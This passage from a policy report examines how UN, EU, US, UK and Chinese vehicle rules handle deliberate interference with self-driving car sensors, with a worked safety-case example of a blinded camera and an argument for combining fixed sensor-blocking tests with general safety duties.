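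The UN's cybersecurity task force considered the proposal on 21 and 22 April. Regulation 155 was not on the Council of the European Union's list of regulations that the forum might amend in June, so the forum was not due to vote on the change then. A separate proposal from May would exempt some added equipment from further assessment if its own cybersecurity risk is negligible and it connects only through an approved interface. That could save work on harmless accessories, but its safety would depend on correctly judging which risks are negligible.

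### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement but not the 1958 one, so only the global regulation concerns it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) states that members are expected to start bringing all or part of a global regulation into national law, and that a country that decides it cannot must explain why in writing.

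NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until at least July 2027. The 15 possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and dealing with emergency crews, but none has security in its title. The agency may be leaving security to its 2022 cybersecurity guidance, which mentions sensor attacks. If the two documents stay separate, engineers who write safety cases could again lack a list of attacks.

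American rules are moving towards requiring reports of fewer, more serious events. NHTSA has asked to renew its incident reporting requirements in a streamlined form. California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed that companies testing automated cars report system failures relevant to driving, instead of every disengagement. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* argues that this would exclude routine, harmless cases. The change could also make interference by people on the street harder to see in the figures, if companies conclude that a car that stopped for a traffic cone has not failed.

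In the UN talks, the United Kingdom has paid particular attention to the people who run driverless services. In October 2026 it suggested considering requirements for how a car should perform when expected remote support does not arrive. Such requirements would be useful if an attacker stranded more taxis at once than the support staff could handle.

China has gone furthest towards detailed national law. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles and will apply to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A Level 3 car must be able to change lanes as part of its fallback if the person in it fails to take over. This makes it less likely to stop in a live lane, provided its sensors can still detect the adjacent lane after an attack. China's delegate said in January 2026 that the national rules were based on the draft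 global regulation, with more detailed provisions, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs.

### One branch of a safety case

Suppose a driverless taxi drives on city streets at up to 50 km/h, and its developer claims that *a blinded front camera does not create unreasonable risk*. The developer could support this claim with five subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence needed | Main doubt |
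|---|---|---|
| The car quickly detects that the camera is blinded | Tests with dirt, covers, low sun and bright light, over part of the view as well as all of it | Interference that leaves the image looking normal |
| The other sensors let it drive safely while it slows down | Track tests with the camera disabled, at night and in rain, with pedestrians and red lights | The attacker may have affected those sensors too |
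| It stops in an acceptable place | Fallback tests on every kind of road in the service area | Some bridges and bends have no such place |
| People are safe while it stands there | Measured response times of remote staff and recovery crews, with several cars stranded at once | The attacker may be standing beside the car |
| It does not set off too early | Tests in which the blockage clears and then returns | An attack that comes and goes |

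The second subclaim is the weakest. If the car takes one second to detect the problem and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the EU rule normally allows in a minimal risk manoeuvre, the distance it covers is

13.9 + 13.9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 38 metres

This takes about four and a half seconds. During that time LiDAR and radar can still detect a pedestrian, but only another camera can read a traffic light, so the subclaim holds only if an attacker does not blind both cameras.

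Ordinary driving data cannot establish that, because they do not show how often a person would cover both. The developer should therefore blind overlapping cameras together in tests, including on the approach to a red light. A car that can no longer read the light could treat it as red. This keeps the car out of the junction but makes it more likely to stop in a traffic lane, so the safety argument then depends more on the third and fourth subclaims.

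Monitoring after launch can test the assumption that camera failures are random. If the same camera fails on three taxis at the same corner in one week, the failures are probably not random, and the developer has to reconsider the safety argument even if none of the cars crashed.

### General duties or fixed attack tests

One argument for a general duty over a list of tests is that cars vary. A test of one front camera reveals much less about a car with 13 cameras than about a car with one. Attack methods also change faster than regulations. Mirror attacks on LiDAR appeared in 2025, and a list of tests written in 2022 would probably have missed them. Manufacturers might also design a car to pass the listed tests and neglect everything else. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators told NHTSA that it supported the draft global regulation's preference for performance-based over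 prescriptive requirements (AAMVA, 2026).

However, a general duty works only if somebody thinks of the attack. If the developer leaves the cone out of the safety case and the assessor does not notice, the car can still win approval. The United Kingdom has already found requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific provision for assessing them. A fixed test sets a minimum that does not depend on which attacks the developer or assessor thinks of, and it lets authorities compare cars.

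Such tests are practical. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, has used one for driver assistance since January 2026. In Euro NCAP's *Sensor Blocking Method* (2025), testers block the forward radar, or all or about half of the forward camera's view. In some tests they do this within two seconds, while the system is working. The system should not carry on with reduced ability, and the driver should learn why it has become unavailable. Euro NCAP had weather, ageing and damage in mind, but the same procedure could represent deliberate covering. For driverless cars, testers would have to assess where the car stops, since there is no driver to warn, and would need a method for LiDAR, which the current procedure lacks.

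A fixed test reveals gross weaknesses better than rare ones. If a car passes *n* independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For ten runs, *p* is about 26%. Showing that the car fails less than 5% of the time takes 59 clean runs. Ten runs are enough to expose a car that never detects a covered camera, but too few to support a claim that a car almost always copes with one.

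It makes sense to set fixed tests for acts that are cheap, well known and unlikely to change, such as covering a camera, taping a sign or putting a cone on the bonnet. Laser attacks and others that depend on a particular sensor suit the safety case better, because the developer knows the sensor and can update the argument when researchers publish new findings.

Authorities may be able to test the effects of sensor attacks without waiting for new rules. Under the draft guidance to Regulation 185, an assessor choosing tests to confirm the manufacturer's results may consider the claims in the safety case, and may test outside the conditions the car was designed for. If the safety case claims that a blinded camera is harmless, the assessor could therefore cover the camera to check the claim. Making such tests compulsory will take longer, as the working group's timetable, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs,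 allows until January 2029 for the final draft amendments in the next phase of its work.
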